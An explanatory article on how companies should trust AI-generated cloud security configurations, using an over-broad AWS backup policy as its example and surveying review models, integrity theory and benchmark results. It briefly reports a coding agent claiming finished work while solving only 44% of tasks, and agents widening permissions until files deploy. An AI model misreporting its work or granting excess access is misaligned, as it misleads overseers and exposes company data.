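# Trust models for AI-generated security configurations and code

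## What it means to trust a generated configuration

A security configuration is the collection of settings that decide who or what may reach a computer system and what they may do there. It includes firewall rules, the permissions on a cloud storage account and the list of ports that a server leaves open. *Misconfiguration of Software and Hardware*, a hazard description from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), distinguishes such settings from a high-level security policy, the document that sets out an organisation's approach to security. Cloud providers also use the word "policy" for a file of permissions, and an access policy of this kind is part of the configuration.

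Engineers once made most of these settings by hand, one machine at a time. Many now use infrastructure as code. They describe servers, networks and permissions in text files, in formats such as Terraform, Ansible or Kubernetes manifests, and tools build what the files describe. Like software, these files sit in a shared repository where colleagues can read each change, and one edited line can alter the permissions of hundreds of machines. Because the files are text, a language model can also write them. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run tools and submit changes with limited human direction, now do some of this work.

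Companies usually trust a human-written change once a colleague has reviewed it. They now have to decide whether to trust a generated change on the same basis or treat it as untrusted until something independent of its author has checked it.

### A backup job with too many permissions

Suppose a company keeps its invoices in one storage bucket (a named container for files) on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and wants a nightly job to copy them somewhere else. An engineer asks a coding agent for an access policy that lets the job read the bucket. The agent returns this:

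```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:s3:::company-invoices",
      "arn:aws:s3:::company-invoices/*"
    ]
  }]
}
```

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), a study of permissions in cloud applications, breaks a policy statement into four parts: a principal (who gets the permission), a resource, the actions, and an effect, which is either allow or deny. The principal does not appear in this file, because AWS takes it from the account or role the engineer attaches the policy to. The resource lines are fine. They name the invoice bucket and, through the final `/*`, every file in it, and a backup job has to read every file.

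The fault is in the action line. The job only needs to list the files (`s3:ListBucket`) and read them (`s3:GetObject`), but the agent wrote `s3:*`. The asterisk is a wildcard that matches every action of the storage service S3 (106 by Yeboah-Duako and Datta's count), including deleting the invoices and opening the bucket to the public.

The asterisk can also appear in the resource field. A policy with the right two actions and `"Resource": "*"` doesn't let the job delete anything, but it does let the job read every bucket in the account, including any that hold passwords or another department's customer data. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute the Capital One breach to this pattern and report that the breach exposed more than 700 buckets.

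Either version is a misconfiguration, which here means a setting that works but grants more access, or gives less protection, than its owner intended. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *misconfiguration* more broadly, as any incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities, so it also covers settings that plainly fail.

### Why the policy looks right

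The policy is valid. When someone writes or edits a policy in the AWS web console, AWS automatically checks it against the grammar of its policy language and asks for a correction if it doesn't comply, according to AWS's *IAM policy validation*. (IAM, Identity and Access Management, is the AWS permission system.) Both versions of the backup policy pass. The policy also deploys without errors, and at two in the morning the job runs, copies the invoices and logs a success without using the permission to delete.

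AWS also offers Access Analyzer, which checks a policy against the policy grammar and AWS's own best practices. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer* lists four kinds of finding: errors, security warnings, general warnings and suggestions. These checks can catch many problems, but neither the grammar nor the best practices specify that this particular job only needs read access, so a clean result does not establish that the policy's permissions match what the job needs.

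A test that counted the copies would catch an ordinary bug in the backup script, such as skipping every file whose name begins with a digit. People also notice quickly when a policy is too narrow, because AWS refuses the request and the job stops with an error. An excess permission produces no error, so people get no feedback about it until an attacker or a faulty script uses it. To find it by testing, an engineer would have to write a test in which the job tries to delete an invoice and which passes only if AWS refuses, and an engineer who thinks of that test has probably already noticed the asterisk.

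Yeboah-Duako and Datta build this asymmetry into their method. They assume that a developer's policy authorises everything the application has to do, but make no assumption about whether it grants more. They then infer from the source code which permissions the application needs. One application in their data manages a task list with five small functions and a single database table. All five functions held the same six permissions but needed only one each, so the function that lists tasks could also delete them.

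These problems predate AI-generated configurations. The study covers 789 open-source AWS applications and does not separate human authors from AI systems. Of these applications, 23.3% had a wildcard in the actions of at least one permission, and 79.8% had one in the resources. Some of these wildcards are harmless, like the `/*` above, but 354 applications let their functions reach any resource in the account. Specialists make mistakes too. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy meant to let its support staff see only metadata.

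In August 2024, for *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*, the security firm Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet to write Terraform code that creates a Windows machine on Microsoft's cloud. Both put the administrator's password in the file, though Claude added a reminder to change it. When the firm asked for a program to generate passwords, both models used Python's ordinary random-number module, which is not a secure source of randomness, instead of the one meant for secrets. The programs looked correct and ran. A handful of prompts to models of that date can't establish a failure rate, but the results show that generated files, like human-written ones, can work without being safe.

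### What a trust model has to specify

Saying that a company "trusts" the backup policy leaves out most of what a trust model specifies: whom or what the company believes, which property that belief concerns, what evidence supports it, and who is responsible for a mistake.

The second question is easy to skip. Last night's successful run is excellent evidence that the job can read the invoices, but it is no evidence that the job can do nothing else.

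Most teams answer these questions, usually implicitly, through the pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged into the shared codebase. The author edits a separate copy of the files, then opens the request with a short description of what changed and why. Automated tests run, and a reviewer reads the changes line by line and asks questions or requests corrections. The author revises, and once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change. In many companies, a deployment tool then applies it to the live system within minutes.

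According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer has to understand the rationale for a change, assess its quality and the risk of integrating it, and judge whether the tests are adequate, all with limited time and incomplete information. Because the information is incomplete, reviewers also rely on factors outside the text. The paper lists the author's record of earlier contributions, familiarity with the subsystem, and responsiveness during the review.

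Those cues are evidence for three reasons. If a colleague has submitted forty access policies and thirty-nine were sound, her record gives a rough estimate of how likely the forty-first is to be sound. If she maintains the backup system, she knows that the job never writes to the bucket, even if the pull request doesn't mention it. And if the reviewer asks "why `s3:*`?", she can explain her reasoning or admit that she pasted the line from somewhere else. For a change as short as the backup policy, these cues may influence the decision more than the text does.

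Reviewers still have these cues when a change is generated, but the cues are weaker evidence of whether the change is sound. The engineer who submits the backup policy may have an excellent record, but she earned it on policies she wrote herself, and she may not have worked out what each line of this one permits. A coding agent will answer the question about the asterisk, but its answer is also generated text that the reviewer has to judge. Rahman and colleagues add that responsibility may be spread over the AI system, the person who prompted it, the submitter and the future maintainers. The practitioners they surveyed reported giving less weight to author-centred cues for such changes.

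Authorship is also a matter of degree. Rahman and colleagues call a change human-authored if a person remained the primary decision-maker, even with AI help, and AI-authored if an AI system produced a substantial part of it. Reviewers seldom have a line-by-line record of authorship, so they have to guess. A provenance label, which records that an AI system wrote all or part of a change, would remove the need to guess, but it would not show whether the change is correct.

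### Trust after review and untrusted by default

Trust after review is the rule that a change may be deployed once a qualified person has read and approved it. Untrusted by default is the rule that a change may not take effect until a check independent of its author has passed, however good the change looks. The two rules answer the four questions differently:

| | Trust after review | Untrusted by default |
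|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the company believes | The reviewer and, through the reviewer, partly the author | The check, and the people who wrote its rules |
| About which property | That the change does its job and is safe enough to merge | Only the property that the check tests, such as "this job can list and read the invoice bucket and do nothing else" |
| On what evidence | A reading of the change, its tests and its description, plus what the reviewer knows about the author | A result that would be the same whoever had written the file |
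| Who answers for a mistake | Usually the author and the reviewer, both known by name | Open: the owner of the check, the person who deployed the change, or both |

Under "trust after review", a colleague opens the pull request for the backup policy, recognises the bucket name, and sees that the job ran in the test account. She then either approves it or notices the asterisk and sends it back. Whether the review protects the company depends on which she does. Under "untrusted by default", the policy cannot be used until a check has compared the actions it grants with a separate statement of what the job needs. `s3:*` fails this check, whoever submitted it. But somebody has to write that statement, and if it also contains `s3:*`, the policy passes and the company is no safer.

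A person can also do the check. If she reads the backup script, notes which actions it calls, and only then opens the policy to compare, her evidence doesn't depend on the policy's author. She doesn't get that independent evidence by just reading the policy and finding nothing odd, even if her conclusion is correct.

Neither rule is specific to AI. A company could also treat its human engineers' work as untrusted by default, or combine the rules and require both a passing check and an approval. Even a perfect file has to wait for approval under the untrusted-by-default rule, because "untrusted" does not describe the file's quality.

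### Older ideas about integrity and trust

Computer security had versions of this problem long before language models. Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for a US Air Force project whose earlier work had concentrated on keeping secrets. He asked instead how to keep information valid. Each piece of information gets an integrity level, according to the damage that sabotaging it could cause, and each person or running program gets one according to how far one can trust them not to do the sabotage. Write $il(x)$ for the level of $x$. Under Biba's strict policy a program $s$ may read an object $o$ only if $il(s) \le il(o)$, and may modify it only if $il(o) \le il(s)$. So if $s$ reads $o_1$ and then writes to $o_2$,

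$$il(o_2) \le il(s) \le il(o_1),$$

and by repeating the step one finds that information never ends up at a higher level than it started from, however many programs pass it along.

If the agent's output has a low integrity level and the company's live permissions have a high one, Biba's strict policy bars the deployment tool from reading the generated file, because the tool needs a high level to change live permissions. The strict policy has no way to promote the file, because levels come from outside the system. Under "untrusted by default", an independent check promotes it. Biba's looser "ring" policy is closer to a modern deployment process because it lets a program read anything but requires it to validate what it reads. Biba assumed that someone had already established that each subsystem worked properly, and he left faults inside it to program verification. The stray asterisk is such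 a fault, so although integrity levels can keep the backup policy out of the live system, someone still has to check whether the policy is correct.

Separation of duty comes from accounting. A clerk who prepares a payment voucher may not issue the cheque for it, though he may issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared, so fraud takes two people. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that data integrity matters more to businesses than secrecy, and they based a policy for computer systems on commercial practices like this one. Code review follows the same principle when a team forbids authors to approve their own changes. But the rule was made for people, and it is hard to apply when a single agent writes the backup policy, its description and its test. If the engineer who prompted the agent then approves the result,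 she is arguably both its independent reviewer and its author.

Zero trust is the most recent of these ideas, and its name sounds the most like "untrusted by default". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication, starts from the premise that trust is "never granted implicitly" and must be continually re-evaluated. Older networks treated anyone inside the company firewall as safe, so an intruder who got in could move around freely. Under zero trust, a decision point judges each request for access to a resource, using factors such as the requester's identity and the state of the device, and grants only the privileges the task needs. Rose and colleagues compare the alternative to an airport, where everyone in the boarding area is trusted because they have passed the security checkpoint, so the area should be as small as possible. A merged codebase resembles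 that boarding area, because once the backup policy is in, later readers tend to assume that someone has looked at it.

But zero trust covers requests for access, not who wrote a file. Suppose the company runs a faultless zero trust system, and an attacker who has taken over the backup job uses its usual machine and credentials to ask to delete the invoices. The decision point checks the access rules in the backup policy, which allow every action on that bucket, so it approves the request.

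## The arguments for and against distrust by default

A company that adopts the rule "untrusted by default" must still decide whether it covers only AI-generated changes or every change. Some people would leave authorship out of the decision altogether. The right choice depends on how many flaws each kind of author introduces, how many of those flaws the company catches, and whether authorship matters for any other reason.

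### Four positions

Some people hold AI-generated work to a stricter standard. Of the 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 61.1% said they require more evidence to approve an AI-authored change than a human-authored one. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (2025) reports a suggestion that teams tag generated code so that managers know it may need closer review, like a junior developer's. Similarly, the UK's Government Digital Service, in *AI coding assistants for developers in HMG*, advises government programmers to treat the assistant as a programmer who lacks experience and can't see the big picture. Wilkes, writing for the consultancy Equal Experts, says teams should treat model output as untrusted input, particularly where it flows into code or configuration. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*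 (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) goes further and wants a human to write any code that touches security or authentication.

The best argument for holding AI-generated policies to a stricter standard is that the usual cues about the author are weaker evidence when a policy is generated, so the reviewer needs other evidence.

Others want AI-generated code held to the same standard as any other code. The UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, last updated in March 2026, requires AI-assisted code to meet the same security expectations as human-written code and to go through the same reviews and controls. Supporters can point out that companies have always merged work from contractors and new hires, and that a policy granting `s3:*` on the invoice bucket does the same damage whoever wrote it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen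 senior practitioners. One of them, who leads development of crew-planning software for airlines, saw generative AI as a continuation of older technology. His customers had relied for decades on optimisation software whose workings they couldn't see. His priority was to keep measuring the outcome.

Bosch and colleagues add that this kind of trust works poorly when failures are silent or feedback comes late. Excess permissions are silent failures, so equal treatment protects the company only if the shared standard includes a check for them.

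A company can also apply the same standard to human and AI-generated code by distrusting both. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* describes a focus group that van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led in July 2026 with 22 software practitioners and academics. One participant said his team had not changed its automated checks, because humans made mistakes too: "It's the same level of distrust." The group agreed that existing tests and code-analysis tools apply equally to human and generated code.

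The best argument for distrusting everyone's code, including code written by people, is that people also write serious bugs and miss them in review. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) recalls Heartbleed, a bug that one person introduced into the encryption library OpenSSL. Code review missed it for two years, and it exposed the private communications of millions of users. Distrusting everyone is also easier to enforce than a stricter standard for AI, which engineers can avoid by not mentioning that they used an agent.

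Official guidance sometimes combines these positions. Defra's *Security*, a page from the UK environment department, requires AI-authored code to meet the same standard and pass the same security gates as hand-written code. It also tells teams to "Treat AI output as untrusted input" and to keep a human approval step between a model and anything that runs a command or merges code. The two instructions are compatible if hand-written code also has to pass human approval.

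De Moura would base trust in a program on whether it passes a check, regardless of who or what wrote it. He works on Lean, a programming language in which a machine can check mathematical proofs. He proposes that an AI system write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and that a piece of software called a kernel check every step of the proof. The kernel is a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit completely, and nothing else, including the AI, has to be trusted. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, similarly wants companies to treat agents as "guilty until proven innocent" and to permit no action without a formal proof that it is safe. In *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, Sonar also calls for an independent check, arguing that a code generator cannot certify its own output, though Sonar sells such checks.

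A valid proof holds even if its author was careless or malicious. The author's report that the work is finished is much weaker evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes tests of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check.

Unlike distrusting everyone, this position allows a company to deploy a change that nobody has read, as long as the proof passes. A company that distrusts every author might still want a person to approve the change, since the proof covers only the property in the specification.

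### The chance that an approved change is flawed

Let $p$ be the share of submitted changes that are flawed, $d$ the catch rate (the share of flawed changes that review stops), and $f$ the share of good changes that review wrongly rejects. Out of $N$ changes, $pN$ are flawed, and $p(1-d)N$ of these get through. The other $(1-p)N$ are good, and $(1-p)(1-f)N$ of these get through. So the chance that an approved change is flawed is

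$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The numbers in this table are invented, and so are all the other values of $p$, $d$ and $f$ in this section.

| Share flawed ($p$) | Catch rate ($d$) | Good changes rejected ($f$) | Approved changes that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.1 | about 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | about 21% |

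Suppose that human authors have $p = 0.1$ and an AI system has $p = 0.3$. The same review then leaves about 6% of approved human changes flawed and about 19% of approved generated ones. To get the second figure down to the first, the catch rate for generated changes has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.87. It's easier to see why from the ratio of flawed to good changes among those approved:

$$\frac{\text{flawed}}{\text{good}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

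The first factor is 1/9 for the human authors and 3/7 for the AI system, nearly four times as high. To compensate, the share of flaws that review misses, $1-d$, has to fall by the same ratio, from 0.5 to about 0.13.

This quantitative argument for a stricter bar depends on $p$ being higher for generated changes. Only measurement can establish whether it is, and the answer may differ between models and tasks. If an AI system had the lower $p$, the same argument would justify a stricter bar for humans.

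In the last row of the table, reviewers become more suspicious without getting better at finding flaws. They reject twice as many good changes and catch no more bad ones, so the share of flawed changes among those approved goes up slightly. If a reviewer rejects changes at random, $d$ equals $f$, and approved changes are as likely to be flawed as submitted ones.

The formula also gives a reason to trust the check. With a catch rate of 0.99 and $f$ at 0.1, about 0.1% of approved changes are flawed at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.5% at $p = 0.3$. The AI system is still about four times worse, but both figures are small enough that many companies would stop caring who wrote the change. A check could plausibly reach that catch rate for one narrow property, such as "this job has no permission outside this list", but reaching it for flaws in general is much harder.

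At lower catch rates, ignoring the author wastes information. The colleague with thirty-nine sound policies out of forty has a $p$ of roughly 1/40. With $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, only about 1.4% of her approved changes are flawed. A company that knows this can spend its reviewers' time on someone else's work, provided she wrote the changes herself.

### Volume and overlapping checks

The formula gives a proportion, but attackers exploit individual flaws, so the number of flaws a company ships also matters. If a team receives 1,000 changes with $p = 0.3$ and catches half of the flawed ones, it ships 150 flaws. If it then adopts a coding agent and receives 2,000 changes with the same $p$, it ships 300 flaws at the same catch rate. If the same reviewers have to hurry and their catch rate falls to 0.35, it ships 390.

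Agarwal and colleagues propose a mechanism for that fall in catch rates. They built a causal theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 engineering articles and Reddit threads, using language models to label the texts and their own judgement to decide what causes what. In the theory, a higher review load makes reviewers read less deeply and lowers their motivation, which makes their reading shallower still. Shallow reading also gives reviewers less practice, so their skill may decline. They describe the theory as proposed and not yet validated. It describes what practitioners believe and does not estimate how far catch rates fall.

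In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies. They found that 47% expected to spend more time on code review in five years, 30% about the same and 23% less. Several respondents attributed the extra work to AI-assisted coding.

One remedy is a second check. Suppose the team with 2,000 changes adds one that would catch 60% of the 600 flawed changes on its own. If its misses are independent of the reviewers' misses, it catches 60% of the 390 flawed changes they let through, and 156 ship. But if it catches everything the reviewers catch, the two together stop the same 360 that the check would catch alone, and 240 ship.

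For the backup policy, the two checks would overlap if the reviewer looked for asterisks and the second check were a program that flags them. Both would stop `s3:*`, but both might let through a policy that listed six actions by name, including `s3:DeleteObject`. A program that compares the policy with a list of what the job needs would stop either version.

A telecom architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues wants the AI system that writes code to be separate from the one that writes its guardrails, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only testers of their own code. "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should", he said. A developer surveyed by Dorner and colleagues worried that an AI reviewer would miss a mistake because an AI had made it. Two different models may also make the same mistakes, and how often they do has to be measured.

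Lean's developers apply the same idea to the check itself. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of the proof-checking kernel, including one in C++ and one in Rust. When two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that its developers might never have found by running that kernel alone.

### Whether authorship matters beyond the flaw rate

So far, the author has mattered only through $p$. There are three arguments that authorship matters in other ways too.

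One argument for distrust by default is that fluent text hides the usual signs of carelessness. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that invented functions are the least harmful kind of hallucination. His reason, quoted in Krycho's *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, is that the real risk is a mistake the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch at once, in code with good variable names and convincing comments.

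This would lower $d$ without changing $p$. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of flaws in changes that look sloppy, because she reads them carefully, and 20% in changes that look tidy, because she skims them. If 60% of flawed human changes look sloppy, her catch rate for them is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. If only 10% of flawed generated changes look sloppy, her catch rate for those is 0.25. With $p$ and $f$ both at 0.1 for human and generated changes, about 6% of the approved human changes and about 8.5% of the approved generated ones are flawed. So the source can matter even when humans and AI systems make mistakes equally often.

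The reviewer can correct for this by no longer treating tidiness as a good sign. Agarwal and colleagues theorise that scepticism towards AI code makes reviewers read more deeply and catch more problems, but work more slowly. The reviewer can apply this scepticism only if she knows that an AI system wrote the change, so the theory is a good argument for a provenance label. It's a weaker argument for an independent check, unless the scepticism turns out to wear off.

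The argument also applies less to some configurations than to ordinary code. The backup policy has no variable names or comments, and AWS's grammar requires much the same layout from careful and careless authors. Longer Terraform files do have names and comments. The pull request description can be persuasive for either kind of file.

Another argument for distrust is that the same mistake can recur across many organisations. Suppose 1,000 companies each need a backup policy, and each policy has a 10% chance of being too broad. If engineers at each company make mistakes independently, about 100 companies end up with a bad policy. If every company instead gets the same answer from the same model, there is a 90% chance that no company has a bad policy and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, and each company's risk is still 10%. But if the shared policy is bad, an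 attacker who works out how to exploit one company can exploit all of them. Real cases would lie between these two, because prompts differ and models vary their answers.

Human mistakes can also spread this way when many companies use one library, as the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL did. A company can look up which version of OpenSSL it runs and install the fix, but a thousand generated policies with the same fault have no common name or version number to search for. Still, a single automatic rule can catch every copy of a shared mistake. Hostile input can also influence what a generator writes, which is why Defra tells teams to treat AI output as untrusted.

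The remaining argument is that the generator can't answer for its work, which can mean that it can't reliably explain the change. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that reviewers of generated code have to reconstruct an intention that no human author formed, which makes review slower and less effective. Little is lost with the backup policy, because the engineer who asked for it knows the job's purpose and can write it down.

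Distrust can also rest on the fact that nobody can hold the generator responsible. One participant in the focus group by van Heesch and colleagues, speaking from a legal point of view, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". GDS assigns sole responsibility for any change to the programmer who uses the assistant. This formally makes someone accountable and gives the programmer a reason to read the file, but members of the focus group doubted that one person could credibly answer for a very large system that AI manages. Accountability doesn't make a particular file correct, so this argument supports requiring a named, competent owner for every change more than a stricter technical check.

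### What distrust costs

Distrust by default makes reviews take longer, and reviewers have little time. Developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues reported spending a median of about three hours a week on review. If each review takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), that is enough time for nine changes. Ten more minutes of checking per change would reduce that to six, while the agent is producing more changes.

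Formal proof has historically taken far more work than that. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, a small operating-system core with 8,700 lines of code as of 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about half a person-day per line of code. De Moura replies that AI is making proof much less laborious. He reports that an AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, with little human guidance, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. He concedes that zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system.

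An access policy is much simpler than either. A program only has to check whether the policy allows any action outside a short list, so the effort of verifying seL4 is a poor guide to the effort of checking a policy. Most of the remaining work is writing the list, and somebody has to keep it up to date as the job changes.

Bosch and colleagues found that some organisations treat the model as untrusted and build protection around it. This can be expensive, requiring duplicate models, separate data stores and more complicated infrastructure, and the researchers don't think every organisation should pay for it.

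A company can reduce the burden by checking some changes more strictly than others. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that requiring human approval for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for risky changes can speed up the rest. Van Heesch and colleagues' focus group agreed that criticality should decide how much oversight a change gets, and one participant defined criticality as uncertainty combined with the cost of changing the decision later. Under this approach, a typo fix in a help page needs little checking, but the backup policy needs a lot because a mistake in it could expose or delete the company's invoices.

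Departments can worry less about AI assistants the closer their own development and deployment systems are to good practice, according to GDS guidance reported in Computer Weekly's *GDS publishes guidance on AI coding assistants*. GDS warns of unacceptable risks when a team develops, maintains and deploys a live service from a single environment.

Once a company has written an automatic check for permissions, running it on human changes as well takes almost no extra effort. This is a reason to distrust everyone's changes, not just AI's, at least for properties that a program can check. The case for singling out AI is stronger where a person has to do the extra checking.

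People also learn to ignore constant alarms. The share of alarms that are justified is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, about 36% of alarms point to a real flaw. If authors improve until $p$ is 0.01 and the check stays the same, only about 5% do. A reviewer who sees about 20 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alarms without reading them, and may dismiss the real one too. Van Heesch and colleagues describe "fly-by approval", in which an agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners.

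This is a strong objection to distrust that consists mainly of warnings and approval prompts. It is weaker against a check that blocks a change until somebody fixes it, because nobody can dismiss the result with a click. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change from running, from an effective gate, which controls what happens next. But if a gate raises many false alarms, engineers under pressure will ask for exceptions or add permissions to the approved list until their changes pass, so a low $f$ matters for gates as well as for warnings.

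Finally, labelling can lead reviewers to send back sound work. If a company receives 1,000 generated changes at $p = 0.3$, 700 of them are sound. Suppose that the label makes reviewers stricter, so that $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and 70 more sound changes come back for rework. If $d$ also rises from 0.5 to 0.87, reviewers stop 111 more flaws, and many companies would accept that trade. If $d$ stays at 0.5, the extra rework doesn't stop any more flaws. Authors also have less reason to label their changes honestly if a label means a longer wait, and the company then loses the information it wanted. The Home Office requires teams to mark AI-assisted changes so that others can trace and audit them, but holds those changes to the same security standard as any others.

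## Tests of how secure generated configurations are

A stricter standard for AI-generated changes makes most sense if $p$, the share of changes that are flawed, is higher for AI systems than for people. Several research groups have asked language models to write infrastructure files and graded the results. They report failure rates from under 10% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and graders.

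### Getting a file to deploy

A flawed configuration can't do harm until somebody deploys it, and most first attempts by models from 2024 and early 2025 did not deploy. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write Terraform code for 458 descriptions of cloud infrastructure from the IaC-Eval benchmark. They ran Terraform's validation on each answer, with an emulator in place of AWS, and then used policy scripts to check whether the valid files matched their descriptions. Terraform rejected 288 files (62.9%), another 46 were valid but didn't match the description, and 124 (27.1%) passed both stages. The researchers did not assess the files' security.

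Most of these failures were easy to notice. The most common error, an argument that the resource doesn't accept, accounted for 326 of the 774 error messages, and Terraform reports the line where it occurs. The 46 files that were valid but wrong are more like the backup policy, because an engineer who looks only at Terraform's output can't tell them from correct files.

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-generated configuration files could be deployed. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services, and each task calls for a template in CloudFormation, AWS's own format. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, and deployed the templates in an otherwise empty AWS account. Depending on the model, between 20.8% and 30.2% of templates deployed at the first attempt. When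 a template failed, the researchers sent the error back to the model and asked for a new version. By the fifteenth attempt, the average success rate had risen to 74.8%, and with advice from a cloud engineer, every model got above 90%.

On average, only 8.4% of the templates passed every applicable rule in Checkov, an open-source scanner that checks infrastructure files against a list of security rules (another passage in the paper gives 9.0%). The best model reached 11.5%.

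The templates became much more likely to deploy but remained poor on security, probably because the error messages the models received between attempts covered only format, syntax and deployment. A coding agent that keeps editing a file until it deploys also gets no feedback about security. An error can give it a reason to add a permission but never to remove one.

### What the percentages count

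The 8.4% looks less alarming beside another figure for the same templates: they passed 75.3% of the individual rules that Checkov applied. A template fails if it breaks a single rule, so a fairly high pass rate per rule can produce a very low pass rate per template. If nine rules apply to a template and it has a 75.3% chance of passing each one independently, its chance of passing all nine is

$$0.753^9 \approx 0.08.$$

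Real rules aren't independent, and the number that apply varies between templates, but the calculation shows that the two figures are compatible. Neither figure measures the share of templates that an attacker could exploit. Checkov has one rule against public storage buckets and another that requires a log of every access to a bucket. A template that breaks only the logging rule counts as a failure, just like one that makes the invoices public.

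The choice of scanner can affect the results even more. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 17 AWS scenarios with two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, and allowed five attempts per task. With detailed security instructions in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 had a pass rate of 23.1% on Checkov and 92.5% on Trivy. The study also confirms that valid files can be insecure. WizardCoder-33B, a smaller open model, produced valid Terraform 77.8% of the time, but none of it passed Checkov.

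Graders also make obvious mistakes. To build a set of scripts with confirmed weaknesses for *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) manually checked 270 scripts that the scanner GLITCH had flagged. Removing the false positives left 148. They note that GLITCH can mistake the string `000000000` for `0.0.0.0`, the address that opens a service to every network.

IaC-Eval had similar problems before Nekrasov and colleagues repaired it. They corrected 117 of its 458 policy scripts, which contained errors or were so strict that they rejected valid alternatives to the reference solution. Only 59% of the reference solutions passed Terraform's planning step. A model could therefore write a correct file and still be marked wrong, so low scores on the original benchmark are partly due to flaws in the benchmark.

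### What a scanner can find in the backup policy

False positives from scanners make generated files look less secure than they are. Scanners also miss faults, and they are most likely to miss excess permissions.

Suppose the company has a second job that deletes invoices once they are ten years old. This job has to list, read and delete files in the invoice bucket, so a correct policy allows those three actions. If a coding agent gives the backup job the same policy, that policy is wrong. A scanner that reads only the policy file must give the same result for both jobs, so its result will be wrong for one of them, however good its rules are.

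Some faults don't depend on the job in this way:

| What the generated file does | Can a fixed rule find the fault? | When the same setting would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the invoice bucket to the public | Yes | Almost never for invoices, though a public website may need an open bucket |
| Allows `s3:*` on the invoice bucket | Only if the rule bans wildcards for a whole service | For an administrator of that bucket |
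| Allows listing and reading on `"Resource": "*"` | Only if the rule bans wildcards in the resource field | For a job that backs up every bucket |
| Allows listing, reading and deleting, each by name, on the invoice bucket | No | For the job that deletes old invoices |

A company can make the rules in the second and third rows stricter, but the rules then also reject some correct policies, which raises $f$, the share of good changes that the check wrongly stops. No setting of the rules catches the fault in the last row, because finding it requires information from outside the file. Yeboah-Duako and Datta got that information from the application's source code.

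For 51 of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a cloud engineer listed the resources and settings each template had to contain. Only 25.2% of the generated templates had all of them. But a list of required items doesn't catch an extra permission either, so a template could pass this test and every Checkov rule and still let the backup job delete invoices.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how many excess permissions their graders missed, so scanner-based results are better evidence about public buckets, open ports and passwords in files than about access policies.

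### How people do

Scanners also find security weaknesses in configurations written by people. Li and colleagues cite one study that found at least one weakness in 10.4% to 40.1% of human-written scripts, depending on the set of projects, and another that found at least one in 17.9% to 32.9% of scripts for the tools Ansible, Chef and Puppet.

Comparing these figures with the 91.6% of DPIaC-Eval templates that broke a Checkov rule doesn't show that models are several times worse, partly because the files differ in size. DPIaC-Eval's reference templates average 155 lines and seven resources, while a script in a repository may do one small thing. If every resource had a 5% chance of containing a flaw, about 30% of files with seven resources would be flawed, compared with 5% of files with one, even if their authors were equally skilled.

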